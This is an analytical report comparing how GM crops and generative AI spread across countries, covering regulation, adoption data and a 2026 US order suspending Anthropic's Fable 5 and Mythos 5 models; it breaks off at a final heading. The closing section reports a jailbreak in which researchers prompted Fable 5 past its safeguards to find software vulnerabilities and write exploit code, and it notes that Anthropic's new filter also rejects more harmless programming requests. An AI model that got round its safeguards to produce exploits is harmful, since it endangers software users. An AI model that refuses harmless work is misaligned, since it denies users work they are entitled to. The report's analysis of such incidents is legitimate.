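The main suppliers of nuclear equipment agreed on common conditions for selling it, but governments never reached a comparable agreement on genetically modified (GM) crops, which carry genes inserted to add a useful trait. Two kinds cover most of the area planted with GM crops. Herbicide-tolerant crops survive a weedkiller sprayed over the whole field, and Bt crops make an insecticidal protein that originally comes from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis*. American farmers began planting both kinds on a large scale in 1996. The European Union stopped approving new GM crops in 1998, and countries that traded with both the United States and the EU had to decide whose example to follow.

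### The split between the United States and the European Union

In the 1980s, American officials decided to regulate GM crops under existing laws and to judge each plant by its characteristics. Plantae's *Global Differences in Regulation of Genetically Modified Crops* calls this product-based regulation. The EU chose process-based regulation, which requires special approval for any crop made using genetic modification. Member states voted on each approval, which then applied throughout the EU.

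By 1998 the EU had approved several GM crops, including a Bt maize that Spanish farmers still grow. But the mad cow disease crisis had damaged public trust in food safety, and in June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would block further approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing GM products. No law required the halt, which lasted until May 2004, when the European Commission, the EU's executive, approved imports of a Bt sweetcorn.

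The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. In 2006 a WTO panel found that the EU had unduly delayed 24 of 27 applications, and that six member states had banned approved products without an adequate risk assessment. The panel did not decide whether GM crops were safe. Its ruling obliged the EU to handle applications on time, but member states could still vote against them. The EU has since approved many GM crops for import but only one more for planting, a starch potato, and a court annulled that approval in 2013. In 2015 the EU let members opt out of growing crops it had approved, and 17 of the 28 did so for their whole territory.

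In 2000, governments adopted a common procedure for trade in living GM organisms, the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, which took effect in 2003. Exporters must get the importing country's consent before first shipping living GM organisms, such as seed, for release into the environment. Grain for food, feed or processing needs only a notice in a shared database and shipping documents stating that it may contain GM material. A government may refuse a product even if scientists are uncertain whether it would do harm. More than 170 parties have joined, but the United States, Canada, Argentina and Australia have not.

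The protocol leaves each decision to the importing country, so two members can both follow it correctly and reach opposite results. It may have slowed adoption by giving cautious governments a legal basis for refusal, but it may also have sped up adoption in countries where companies previously had no way to apply for approval. A stronger agreement could also have sped up or slowed adoption, depending on whose rules it extended. European farmers could have planted GM crops earlier if Europe had accepted American approvals, while farmers in the Americas would probably have waited longer under European procedures.

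### How quickly farmers adopted GM crops

Farmers who could buy GM seed often had good reason to. Klümper and Qaim's 2014 review of farm surveys and field trials found that GM crops raised yields by 22% and farm profits by 68% on average (cited in Han, 2026, *GM Crops and Trade Policies*). These averages come from places where people already grew or tested the crops, so farmers elsewhere might gain less.

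American soybean growers adopted genetically modified seed quickly. According to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Adoption of Genetically Engineered Crops in the United States*, herbicide-tolerant varieties rose from 17% of the soybean area in 1997 to 68% in 2001 and 94% in 2014. Bt maize spread more slowly at first, from 8% of the maize area in 1997 to 19% in 2000, but reached 87% in 2025. Until 2003 it protected against only one pest, the European corn borer, so it was of little use to farmers who had few corn borers. Later varieties also protected against other insects, which probably gave more farmers a reason to buy the seed.

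The table gives the year in which GM varieties reached 10% of a crop's harvested area and the number of years they then took to reach 90%. The estimates come from *Diffusion of Genetically Modified Crop Technology*, a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper by de Grazia, Rada and Graff.

| Country | Soybeans | Cotton | Maize |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1997, 10 years | 1996, 14 years | 1998, 15 years |
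| Argentina | 1998, 3 years | 2003, 3 years | 2000, 12 years |
| Canada | 1999, never reached 90% | – | 1998, 22 years |
| Brazil | 2003, 11 years | 2006, 12 years | 2009, 13 years |
| South Africa | 2002, 11 years | 1998, 7 years | 2003, 15 years |
| India | – | 2005, 6 years | – |
| China | – | 2000, 13 years | – |

The thresholds are shares of the whole crop, whereas Griliches used shares of each state's own ceiling for hybrid corn. Canadian soybeans levelled off at no more than 82%, so they have no figure for speed. An average of the numbers in the table would therefore leave out a case in which adoption levelled off before covering the whole crop.

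The United States started first but did not adopt fastest. Monsanto, which developed herbicide-tolerant soybeans, had no patent on the trait in Argentina, and farmers there could legally save seed from their harvest, which kept soybean seed cheap. Bt cotton seed was much more expensive there, and an early study that de Grazia and colleagues cite found that its price held back adoption in the first three years. GM cotton reached 40% of Argentina's cotton area only in 2005, then rose to 92.5% in 2006.

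National approval rules also affected the starting dates. Australia reached 10% GM cotton one year after the United States, which de Grazia and colleagues attribute partly to its voluntary approval system at the time. Brazil took ten years. A Brazilian court blocked the first GM soybean in 1998, but Brazil, acting alone, had trouble enforcing the ban while Argentina sold the seed openly. Farmers in the south planted seed smuggled from Argentina, and in 2003 the government legalised the sale of their harvest. The 2003 starting date for Brazilian soybeans may therefore partly reflect when officials began counting them.

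### Why the worldwide average is misleading

Farmers planted a record 216.0 million hectares of GM crops in 2025, 2.5% more than the year before, according to AgriBusiness Global's *AgbioInvestor Updates GM Monitor with 2025 Global GM Crop Data*. This is about 14% of the world's cropland. Estimates for 2024 differ slightly. AgbioInvestor's *Total GM Crop Areas Increased in 2024* (2025) gives 209.8 million hectares, while ISAAA, a non-profit that promotes agricultural biotechnology, counts 218.7 million in 31 countries, as quoted in HumanProgress' *The Global Proliferation of GM Crops*.

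Most of this land is in a few countries. In 2024 the United States planted 75.4 million hectares and Brazil 67.9 million, together 68% of AgbioInvestor's total. Argentina and Canada bring the share to 85%. The land is even more concentrated by crop. The *Global GM Crop Area Review* (2024) reports that soybeans, maize, cotton and canola made up 99% of the area in 2023, while GM rice covered about 50,000 hectares and GM wheat about 40,000.

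The 14% average for GM crops combines adoption curves that are almost complete with others that have barely begun, so it doesn't show that GM crops as a whole are early in their S-curve. Herbicide-tolerant varieties cover 96% of American soybean land. In China, GM cotton passed 90% in 2013, but de Grazia and colleagues cite an estimate that GM varieties would make up only 7% of China's maize area in 2025. GM adoption among India's cotton growers rose from 10% to 90% in six years, yet in 2010 the Indian government suspended the release of a Bt aubergine that Bangladesh approved three years later.

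Past growth in the worldwide total was also a poor guide to future growth. Planted area rose by only 4% between 2014 and 2019, as the main markets filled up, but then grew by another 16% by 2025. China's GM area increased by 79% in 2025, as the country continued its commercial release of GM maize and soybeans, while the American area shrank slightly. How far the worldwide total could grow depended on which crops governments would approve next, which nobody could predict from the earlier growth.

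Countries can also use GM crops without growing them. De Grazia and colleagues found that 74% of approvals between 1992 and 2024 were for imports. ISAAA's *Global Status of Commercialized Biotech/GM Crops* (2026) counts 73 countries that have adopted GM crops since 1996, 29 of them only as importers. The EU plants almost no GM crops, but European livestock eat large amounts of imported GM soybean meal, so EU adoption is substantial when measured by consumption.

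### How one market's rules affected farmers elsewhere

Grain from many farms passes through the same silos and ships, so a small quantity of an unapproved variety can close a foreign market to a country's entire crop. Farmers may therefore reject a seed that their own government allows.

Canadian regulators approved a GM flax in the 1990s, but growers feared losing their European customers and had it withdrawn in 2001. When European importers found traces of it in 2009, they largely stopped buying Canadian flax. Monsanto dropped its herbicide-tolerant wheat in 2004 after opposition from foreign buyers and the North American farmers who supplied them. For more than a decade from 1998, Argentina generally approved only GM crops that the EU already accepted as imports.

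Other large importers had similar influence. In 2013 China began rejecting American maize shipments that contained a variety approved in the United States but not yet in China. American farmers sued the variety's developer, Syngenta, which paid about $1.5 billion to settle. In 2020 Argentina approved a drought-tolerant wheat on condition that Brazil, its main customer, accept it. Brazil did so the following year.

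Export markets help explain why GM soybeans and cotton spread much further than GM wheat. Europe needed soybeans for animal feed and accepted the first GM variety before it halted new approvals, and few buyers of cotton clothing ask whether the cotton is GM. People eat wheat directly, and more of them object to GM food than to GM feed. But foreign rules are probably only part of the reason GM wheat spread so little. Seed companies also had less to gain from wheat, because many growers replant part of their harvest instead of buying new seed every year.

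How strongly one market's rules affect other countries depends on how much it costs to keep products for different markets apart. An AI company can often offer different versions of an online service in different countries, so the EU AI Act may affect users elsewhere less than European import rules affected Canadian flax growers.

Approval costs matter too. De Grazia and colleagues cite an average cost of $115 million to develop and commercialise a GM crop between 2017 and 2022. Recognising foreign approvals lowers the cost of entering another market. Vietnam does this unilaterally, allowing a GM product as food or feed if at least five developed countries have approved it. Even with such recognition, GM seed needs local breeding, as hybrid corn did.

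### European influence and other explanations in Africa

In 2018 only three African countries grew GM crops commercially: South Africa, Sudan and eSwatini. South Africa's 2.7 million hectares made up about nine tenths of the continent's GM crop area, according to ISAAA (2020). In *Starved for Science* (2008), the American political scientist Robert Paarlberg blamed European influence for Africa's slow adoption of GM crops. He argued that European donors, campaign groups and food importers, along with UN agencies, had encouraged African governments to copy strict rules that wealthy Europeans could bear but poor farmers could not.

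The food shortage of 2002 is one of his main examples. The United States offered southern African countries maize that included GM grain. Zimbabwe and Mozambique wanted it milled so that nobody could plant it, while Zambia refused it even as flour. Zambian officials cited health risks and the danger that GM maize would mix with local crops and harm exports to Europe. European rules thus appear to have influenced African governments' decisions about food meant for their own people. American policy also contributed, because the United States did not separate GM maize from other maize.

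Aid also influenced legislation. With international funding, a UN programme helped many African governments draft biosafety laws to implement the Cartagena Protocol. Most of these laws require case-by-case approval, which is slow in a country with few specialists to review applications. But without a law, companies often had no legal way to sell GM seed. The programme may therefore have delayed adoption in some countries and made it possible in others.

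European influence does not easily explain the differences between African countries. South Africa sold large amounts of food to Europe and still approved GM crops in the 1990s. Burkina Faso, a former French colony, approved Bt cotton and adopted it rapidly from 2008. Its cotton companies later abandoned the crop for commercial reasons because, as de Grazia and colleagues report, ginning machines extracted less lint from the GM bolls than from conventional ones. The companies planned to return entirely to conventional seed by 2018.

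The available crops were also a poor match for much of African farming. Companies developed GM traits mainly for maize, soybeans, cotton and canola, while many Africans depend on cassava, sorghum, millet, yams and cowpeas. Nigeria and Ghana have since approved an insect-resistant cowpea, which public researchers developed with a gene from Monsanto. Crop suitability is only part of the explanation, because many African countries that grow maize have never approved a GM variety.

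The seed market may be part of the explanation in those countries, because many smallholders save their own seed, which gives companies little reason to pay for breeding and approval. The TELA project, a partnership between public institutes and seed companies, provides drought-tolerant and insect-resistant maize to African breeders without charging royalties. Several countries are now launching its varieties, and AgbioInvestor's director expects Africa to contribute to future growth in the area planted with GM crops.

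Domestic politics also mattered. Kenya passed a biosafety law in 2009 but banned GM food imports in 2012, after a French study claimed that GM maize caused tumours in rats. The journal later retracted the study, but Kenyan ministers kept the ban for another nine years. A new president lifted it in 2022, during a drought, and opponents went to court to stop him.

Paarlberg's account is most convincing on why governments refused food aid and how they designed biosafety laws. It explains low adoption in general less well, because even a government under no European pressure would have found few suitable seeds available. The causes are also hard to separate, because countries with small seed markets tended to rely more on foreign aid, and companies had less reason to lobby governments where they expected few sales.

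### The EU's rules for new genomic techniques

Newer methods such as CRISPR can change a plant's own genes without adding any from an unrelated species. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that plants made by new mutagenesis techniques came under the existing GM legislation. The United States and Argentina treated many gene-edited plants more leniently, so Europe and the Americas seemed likely to repeat their earlier split over GM crops.

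The EU has now moved partly towards the American approach. According to the European Commission, it adopted a regulation on plants from certain new genomic techniques on 17 June 2026, and the regulation entered into force on 16 July. *The NGT Plant Protection Landscape* (2026), by the law firm Reddie & Grose, describes two categories. Category 1 plants have changes that could have occurred naturally or through conventional breeding, and are exempt from GM legislation. Category 2 plants have more complex changes and remain under it. Member states may restrict or ban the growing of category 2 plants, according to ISAAA's *European Parliament Approves New Rules for Genomic Techniques in Agriculture*.

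The old rules remain in force until the new ones start to apply on 17 July 2028, ten years after the court's judgment. The Commission still has to specify how developers will prove that a plant belongs in category 1. Slovakia has sued at the Court of Justice to overturn the regulation, and a German organic breeding association and others have brought a case at the EU's General Court with the same aim, according to *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* from GMWatch, a campaign site critical of GM crops. Slovakia's own association of plant breeders opposes its government's lawsuit and wants it to prepare for the new rules instead, the news agency TASR reported in *Šľachtitelia vyzývajú vládu, aby pripravila kvalitnú implementáciu NGT*.

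Even if the regulation survives, it will not open European fields to the GM crops that dominate in the Americas. Plants engineered to tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides stay in category 2, even when the genetic change is small.

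## The measured spread of generative AI since 2022

Generative AI, software that produces text, images or computer code on request, reached a mass market in November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT. Unlike GM seed, it did not need government approval in most countries before people could use it, and it ran on phones and computers they already owned. By mid-2025, Microsoft was estimating generative AI use in 147 economies. The long adoption lags of earlier technologies have largely disappeared for generative AI, and countries now differ mainly in how many people use it and how much they use it.

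### How Microsoft estimates the number of users

Microsoft sells an AI assistant, Copilot, and rents out computing power for AI, so it benefits when governments treat low adoption as a problem to fix. Its estimates are still useful because few others cover poor countries at all. Misra, Wang and colleagues, in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, explain how the company makes them. They start with usage records from Windows computers whose owners share this data, and look for visits to any of 19 AI services, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek. They then calculate:

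share of people aged 15 to 64 using AI = share of Microsoft users who use AI × share of people with a computer × adjustment for phones

For the first term, they leave out anyone with less than 90 minutes of use in a month, because people who barely use their computers would lower the AI share. In countries where unusually few people share their data, mainly in parts of Europe, they blend the local figure with the world average. Suppose the raw figure is 40%, the world average is 20%, and people share data half as often as the average. The two figures then get equal weight, so the estimate is 30%. This makes noisy estimates steadier but can hide real differences between countries.

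For the second term, Misra and colleagues estimate the number of computers and tablets per working-age person, then rescale it so that the country with the fewest gets 0.1 and a country at the 90th percentile gets 1. If the lowest country had 2 devices per 100 people, the formula would treat it as if 10% of people had one. They added the 0.1 minimum because estimates for poor countries would otherwise be unrealistically low. Some of the estimated use in the poorest countries therefore comes from this assumed minimum.

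The adjustment for phones is harder to check. Misra and colleagues assume that AI use divides between phones and computers in the same way as other web traffic, and that people who use AI on a computer are no more likely than others to use it on a phone. If 16% of people use AI on a computer and 13% on a phone, then about 2% use both under the second assumption, and the total is 27%. If everyone who used AI on a phone also used it on a computer, the total would be 16%. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that the real overlap is probably larger than they assume, which would make their estimate too high. They expect the error to be small but do not measure it.

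Microsoft had too little data on some countries and gave them a regional average, which is why Nigeria, Ghana and Mali all appear at 8.71%. A study that treated these as three separate observations would count the same average three times.

#### China and other countries with weak coverage

Misra and colleagues warn that their data are limited in Russia and Iran, and partly limited in China. China matters most for the world total because it has almost a fifth of the world's working-age people.

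China's estimated share rose from 8% to 20% after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a popular free chatbot in January 2025. The figure for early 2026 was only 16.4%, according to Forsal.pl's *AI dodatkowo pogłębia podział świata na bogatą północ i ubogie południe*, which notes that official Chinese statistics had shown a much higher figure. Some people may have stopped using AI after trying DeepSeek, or moved to services that Microsoft did not count. The list of 19 leaves out Doubao, a widely used chatbot from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok.

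Microsoft plans to count more services in its next report and expects China's figure in particular to rise, according to ETN's *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille*. If the wider count raised China's figure by ten percentage points, the world figure would rise by almost two points without any change in actual use. That is nearly twice the latest quarterly increase, so a forecaster would need to separate the effect of the wider count from real growth.

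### Growth from early 2025 to mid-2026

The first three rows of the table come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The last row comes from The Korea Times' *Korea's AI adoption rate over 40%, ranks 12th place globally* (2026), which summarises Microsoft's second-quarter report. Microsoft uses "Global North" for wealthy, industrialised countries wherever they are, and "Global South" for developing ones.

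| Period | World | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 15.1% | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 16.3% | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 17.8% | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 18.8% | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The increase fell from 1.5 points in the first quarter of 2026 to 1.0 in the second, but growth did not necessarily slow, because Microsoft switched from half-yearly to quarterly figures in 2026. If each figure is an average for its period, the first increase covers about four and a half months, from the middle of the previous half-year to the middle of the first quarter, and the second covers three months. Growth was then about 0.2 points a month during 2025 and 0.33 in both later intervals.

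Microsoft says the gap between North and South is widening. This is true in percentage points, but the ratio has hardly changed. From the first half of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, users per person grew by about 26% in the North and 24% in the South. When two groups grow at similar rates from different levels, the gap in points widens. If adoption followed an S-curve and both groups had the same ceiling, the gap would later shrink, but it is too early to tell from the data whether the ceilings are the same.

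By Microsoft's measure, the South's rate of generative AI use is 56% of the North's. Fink and colleagues found a similar average of 53% when they compared developing with advanced economies across 31 older technologies, though they mostly measured quantities of equipment or output, while Microsoft's measure covers people. Still, generative AI reached poor countries far sooner than most earlier technologies did, but it has not clearly narrowed the usual gap in use.

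National figures vary much more than the two group averages. In the second quarter of 2026, the United Arab Emirates had the highest share at 73.3%, followed by Singapore at 64.3%, Ireland at 49.9% and France at 49.6%. ITPro's *Microsoft says AI is causing a workforce rupture among British businesses* puts the United States 21st at 33.0%, although American companies make many of the leading models. At the low end, Microsoft's estimates for the first half of 2025 put Cambodia at 4.6% and Cuba at 5.7%. The Emirates' share was already 59.4% then, about 13 times Cambodia's.

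### Whether generative AI spread faster than computers and the internet

Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* calls AI the "fastest-spreading technology in human history" because more than 1.2 billion people used it in under three years. That figure appears to include people who tried it and stopped. Microsoft estimated that 15.1% of working-age people were using AI in the first half of 2025, which corresponds to about 800 million users.

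*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, makes a more careful comparison. Their survey found that 39% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in August 2024. They measured each technology's spread from its first mass-market product, choosing ChatGPT for generative AI and the IBM PC for personal computers. For the internet they chose 1995, when it opened fully to commercial traffic. The last column of the table shows the results of counting from earlier milestones instead.

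| Technology | Share of Americans using it | Years since the first mass-market product | Years since an earlier milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | 39% in 2024 | 2 | 7 (the transformer, the design behind modern chatbots, 2017) |
| Internet | 20% in 1997 | 2 | 28 (ARPANET, the research network that preceded it, 1969) |
| Personal computer | 20% in 1984 | 3 | 9 (the Altair, a computer sold as a kit, 1975) |

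Generative AI stays ahead if we count from an earlier date for all three technologies, but it loses its lead over the internet if we do so only for generative AI. The US Commerce Department found in *Falling Through the Net* (2000) that 44% of Americans were online by August 2000, about five years after the internet opened to commercial use. Generative AI took seven years from the invention of the transformer to reach 39%. This comparison is unfair because it counts the years of development for only one of the two technologies, as does the comparison of adoption lags for solar power and 4G.

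Counting from the mass-market date is reasonable for measuring how quickly people take up a finished product. It is less useful for predicting how long a laboratory result will take to reach users, because it leaves out the years in which a product might fail or need more work.

Generative AI also benefited from the personal computer and the internet, the technologies it is usually compared with. In 1981 a household had to buy an expensive machine to use a personal computer at home, while in 2022 most people who were already online could try ChatGPT for free within minutes. An AI system that needed new equipment, such as a household robot, would not have that advantage.

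#### Differences between surveys and usage records

Misra and colleagues estimated that the American share held steady at about 25% in early 2025, well below the 39% that the economists had found in August 2024. Surveys can count people who use AI only on a phone, whereas Microsoft has to estimate their number indirectly. But people who answer online surveys may be more comfortable with technology than average, and they may overstate their use.

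Survey results also depend on the question and on who answers it. Misra and colleagues cite a survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, in which 23% of adults had used ChatGPT by early 2024. This figure covers one product and includes people over 65, few of whom had tried it. Changes within one series are therefore safer evidence than differences between two series, which cannot reliably be combined into a single adoption curve.

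### Why use differs between countries

#### Income

Richer countries use more AI. Misra and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.83 between a country's GDP per person and its share of users, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched perfectly. However, their method produces some of this correlation because it multiplies AI use among Microsoft users by a measure of computer ownership, which rises with income. Even if 30% of Microsoft users in every country used AI, the estimates would still be higher for rich countries.

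The September 2025 *Economic Index* report from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, uses data that don't depend on Windows computers. It compares each country's share of Claude use with its share of the world's working-age population. Singapore's share of use was 4.6 times its share of that population, while the ratio was 3.6 for the United States and 0.27 for India. A country with 1% higher income per person had about 0.7% more use per person. This supports the link with income, but Claude's users may not be typical, since many of them write software. Anthropic also does not offer Claude in China or Russia, and it has a commercial interest in showing that its product is useful.

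The United States does much better in Anthropic's figures than in Microsoft's, perhaps partly because the two companies measure different things. Anthropic measures the amount of use, so a programmer who uses Claude all day counts far more than someone who asks one question a month, whereas Microsoft counts each of them as one user.

Income also leaves large differences unexplained. In Microsoft's data for early 2025, Spain, Kuwait and Japan all had a GDP per person between $33,500 and $33,800, but the estimated share of users was 39.7% in Spain, 17.7% in Kuwait and 16.7% in Japan. Jordan's share was 25.4%, though its income per person was about an eighth of Japan's.

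#### Internet access and digital skills

Misra and colleagues argue that lack of internet access, rather than lack of interest, is the main obstacle to AI use in many poor countries. Across the 111 economies with their own estimates, 17% of working-age people used AI, compared with only 9% in the 15 with the lowest internet access. Among people with internet access, however, use was higher in those 15 economies (23%) than in the rest (20%). In Zambia, 12% of all working-age people used AI, but 34% of those online did.

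Zambians who are offline might not use AI as much if they were connected, because people already online in a poor country tend to be younger, wealthier and better educated. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that new internet users may differ from early ones. Dividing by a small online population also magnifies errors. The same calculation gives Burundi 55%, higher than Norway's figure, because it divides a regional average by Burundi's very low rate of internet access.

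Microsoft's figures for the first quarter of 2026 allow a rough test for the South as a whole:

| | Global North | Global South |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity access | 98.1% | 88.9% |
| Internet access | 90.1% | 65.7% |
| Digital skills | 70.1% | 48.2% |
| Uses generative AI | 27.5% | 15.4% |

About 23% of people with internet access in the South used AI, compared with 31% in the North. If the South had the North's level of internet access and 23% of its online population still used AI, its overall share would rise from 15.4% to about 21%, closing nearly half of the gap. Matching the North's level of digital skills would close a little under 60% by the same calculation, but the two effects overlap because people rarely acquire digital skills without an internet connection. The calculation is approximate because it combines shares of the whole population with shares of the working-age population.

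Governments could address this obstacle together by funding electricity and internet networks. Based on these figures, that could raise AI use substantially in poor countries, but a large difference would probably remain. Each government could also do much of the work alone by licensing more internet providers or lowering taxes on phones.

#### Language

Chatbots used to work much better in English than in most other languages. Microsoft reports that countries where people mainly speak languages with little digital text have lower AI use, even after adjusting for income and internet access. It also attributes recent growth in Asia to better language support. Between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, the share of people using AI rose by 43% in South Korea, 36% in Thailand and 34% in Japan.

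The timing fits this explanation only loosely. By August 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about 80% on a Japanese version of a general knowledge test, compared with about 50% for GPT-3.5 in 2023, yet Japan still had one of the lowest rates of use among rich countries in early 2025. Use grew later that year after models improved further in Japanese, but OpenAI had also added popular image tools, and new government policies were taking effect. Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* likewise attributes South Korea's rise to government policy and popular consumer features as well as models' better Korean.

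Countries that share a language can also differ widely in AI use. Spain's share in early 2025 was more than twice that of Mexico (16.7%) or Argentina (17.8%). Dialects and local knowledge may matter, but they are unlikely to explain so large a gap. Good language support does not guarantee high use, although poor support can limit it. Joint funding for neglected languages would therefore help most where people already have internet access.

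#### Legal availability

Some people cannot legally sign up for the leading American services because their government blocks the services or the companies do not offer them in their country. Microsoft found that DeepSeek was strongest in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus, where American services are restricted or unavailable.

China provides the best evidence that a newly available product can change adoption quickly. Its estimated share of users more than doubled in the months after DeepSeek's release, while the American share stayed around 25%. A general increase in interest would probably have affected both countries. But Chinese users already had other legal chatbots, so the increase also reflects that DeepSeek was free, capable and heavily publicised. This comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of legal access from the effects of price and quality.

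Russia's low share could be another sign that access matters. In early 2025 it was 7.6%, compared with 12.7% in Kazakhstan, which has a similar income per person but has access to ChatGPT. Microsoft's data are especially weak for Russia, so the true difference could be smaller. Iran's estimated use grew by 31% between early 2025 and early 2026 despite restrictions.

DeepSeek's release also shows how a single company can widen access without any agreement between governments. It published its model under a licence that lets anyone copy and run it, so a coordinated limit is harder to enforce than one on a service that runs only on its owner's computers. If governments agreed to restrict that kind of service and the company complied, millions of users could lose access in a day, whereas an export ban on mobile phones would leave people with the phones they had.

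### Occasional use, regular use and changes in how people work

Microsoft's measure counts a student who tried a chatbot once the same as an engineer who uses one all day. The American survey measures how often people use generative AI, at least among workers. In 2024 about a quarter had used it for their jobs in the previous week, but only about a tenth used it every working day. The low estimate of AI-assisted working hours in Narayanan's slides also comes from this survey.

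How people use AI also varies by country. According to Blu Radio's *Colombia se consolida como el país líder de Sudamérica*, Microsoft analysed conversations with Copilot and found that people in the South used it relatively more for schoolwork, learning skills and creating content, while people in the North used it relatively more to find information, get advice and research purchases. Copilot's users may differ from those of other chatbots, but the result suggests that two countries with the same share of users could see different economic effects. For example, help with homework could raise productivity years later, when students start work, but help with shopping may never raise it.

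#### Firms

Figures for firms vary even more with the question asked. Misra and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey, published in 2025, in which 78% of organisations used AI in at least one business function. The US Census Bureau found 5.4% of American firms used AI to produce goods or services in February 2024. Both figures are too old to describe current use, but the difference between them explains why reports on business adoption often seem to conflict.

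McKinsey's respondents came from many countries and were not a random sample of the world's firms. A large company counted as using AI if even one department did, and the question covered all kinds of AI. The Census Bureau sampled businesses of all sizes, most of which are small, and asked about a narrower use. Unlike the Census Bureau, McKinsey also sells advice on adopting AI. The Census Bureau's figure is the better guide to how many American firms used AI in production at the time. But large firms employ many people, so the share of workers in firms that used AI was probably higher than 5.4%.

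Many workers can report using AI even when their organisation has changed little. Goron reports that 63% of Irish workers in Microsoft's 2026 survey used AI tools at work, up from 56% a year earlier, but only 40% said they had received enough training or guidance. Many employees may therefore be fitting AI into their existing tasks on their own. Factories that used electricity in a similar way, with a new motor turning the old shafts, made only modest gains.

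#### Software development

Software is the field where the data most clearly suggest a change in how people work. On GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where developers store and share code, uploads of code changes rose from 213 million in the first quarter of 2025 to 380 million a year later. Proposed changes involving AI agents, systems that carry out several steps of a task with little human help, rose from 83,000 in May 2025 to 2.3 million in March 2026.

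These numbers show that developers are delegating more work, but they don't measure how much value that work adds. An agent can split a job into many small uploads, and some of the code may be of little use. Software firms also had fewer obstacles than most because their work was already digital, they could test much of an agent's output automatically, and they did not need a new building. Hospitals or factories could take much longer to make comparable changes, even with equally capable AI.

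#### Present chatbots and transformative AI

Using today's chatbots is not the same as adopting transformative AI, and Microsoft's series might not even show when such a system arrived. If the system were released as an update to ChatGPT, most of its first users would be people Microsoft already counted, so the share of users would barely change even as their work changed completely.

A transformative system could still spread faster because hundreds of millions of people would already have accounts and some experience with AI. But access might be more limited than it is for chatbots, since the system could cost too much to offer for free and governments might treat it as a security risk. The rapid spread of free chatbots is therefore good evidence that companies can deliver AI to most countries quickly when they want to and governments let them, but much weaker evidence of how quickly firms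 would reorganise around a far more capable system.

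## Government decisions on access to chips and AI models

On 12 June 2026, people in every country lost access to Claude Fable 5, an AI model that Anthropic had released three days earlier. The US government had ordered the company to stop foreigners from using it, and no other government took part in the decision. Governments can also act earlier by restricting the chips that train and run AI, or they can apply privacy and competition law to finished products. Some of these measures work only if other countries help.

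### The US order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 together on 9 June. They share an underlying model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Fable 5 is for the general public and has safeguards that block most hacking-related requests. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for fixing weaknesses before attackers find them.

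| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases it to the public | Anthropic releases it to selected partners |
| 12 June | US bars foreign nationals; Anthropic disables it for everyone | The same |
| 26 June | Still unavailable | US allows access for a list of American organisations |
| 30 June | US lifts the controls | US lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Begins returning worldwide | Most foreign partners still waiting |
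| 10 September | Available | EU confirms that its cybersecurity agency has access |

#### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). His order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak, a way to get past a model's safeguards. They had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The administration also complained that Anthropic had not taken Amazon's concerns seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

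Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that if the government recalled every model with such a weakness, companies would have to stop releasing new ones. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted them to do so through a transparent process set out in law.

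Anthropic later tested its claim about other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that at least eight other models could write the same exploit code, including the company's own much less capable Haiku 4.5. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also rejects harmless programming requests more often.

If weaker models can do the same thing, withdrawing Fable 5 because of this technique added little security. But the tests do not show what a broader jailbreak might have allowed, and Anthropic thinks nobody can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. Anthropic ran the tests itself while preparing to sell shares to the public. The government's case is harder to assess because it gave few details. The two sides were already in a legal dispute, after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance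 or fully autonomous weapons and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk.

The order's legal basis was also uncertain. Lutnick relied on a power over emerging technologies in a 2018 export control law. An expert consulted by Reuters said the department had never used that power before. Other specialists doubted that it applied, because customers use these models remotely and Anthropic does not ship them anywhere. Anthropic complied anyway, so the order took effect immediately.

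#### Why a rule about foreigners affected everyone

The order applied to foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, explains that enforcing such a rule selectively was impractical on a cloud service shared by many customers. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for Americans too, and asked Amazon's cloud division to revoke access in all regions, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*.

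A single government could have this effect because one American company controlled access to the models. Unlike Brazilian farmers, who could plant smuggled GM soybeans despite a ban, users of Fable 5 had no copy of the model that they could keep using.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that some early testers, including the technology company Cisco, kept access to a preview version of Mythos from April. Anthropic's older models also remained available to everyone.

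#### The slower return of Mythos 5

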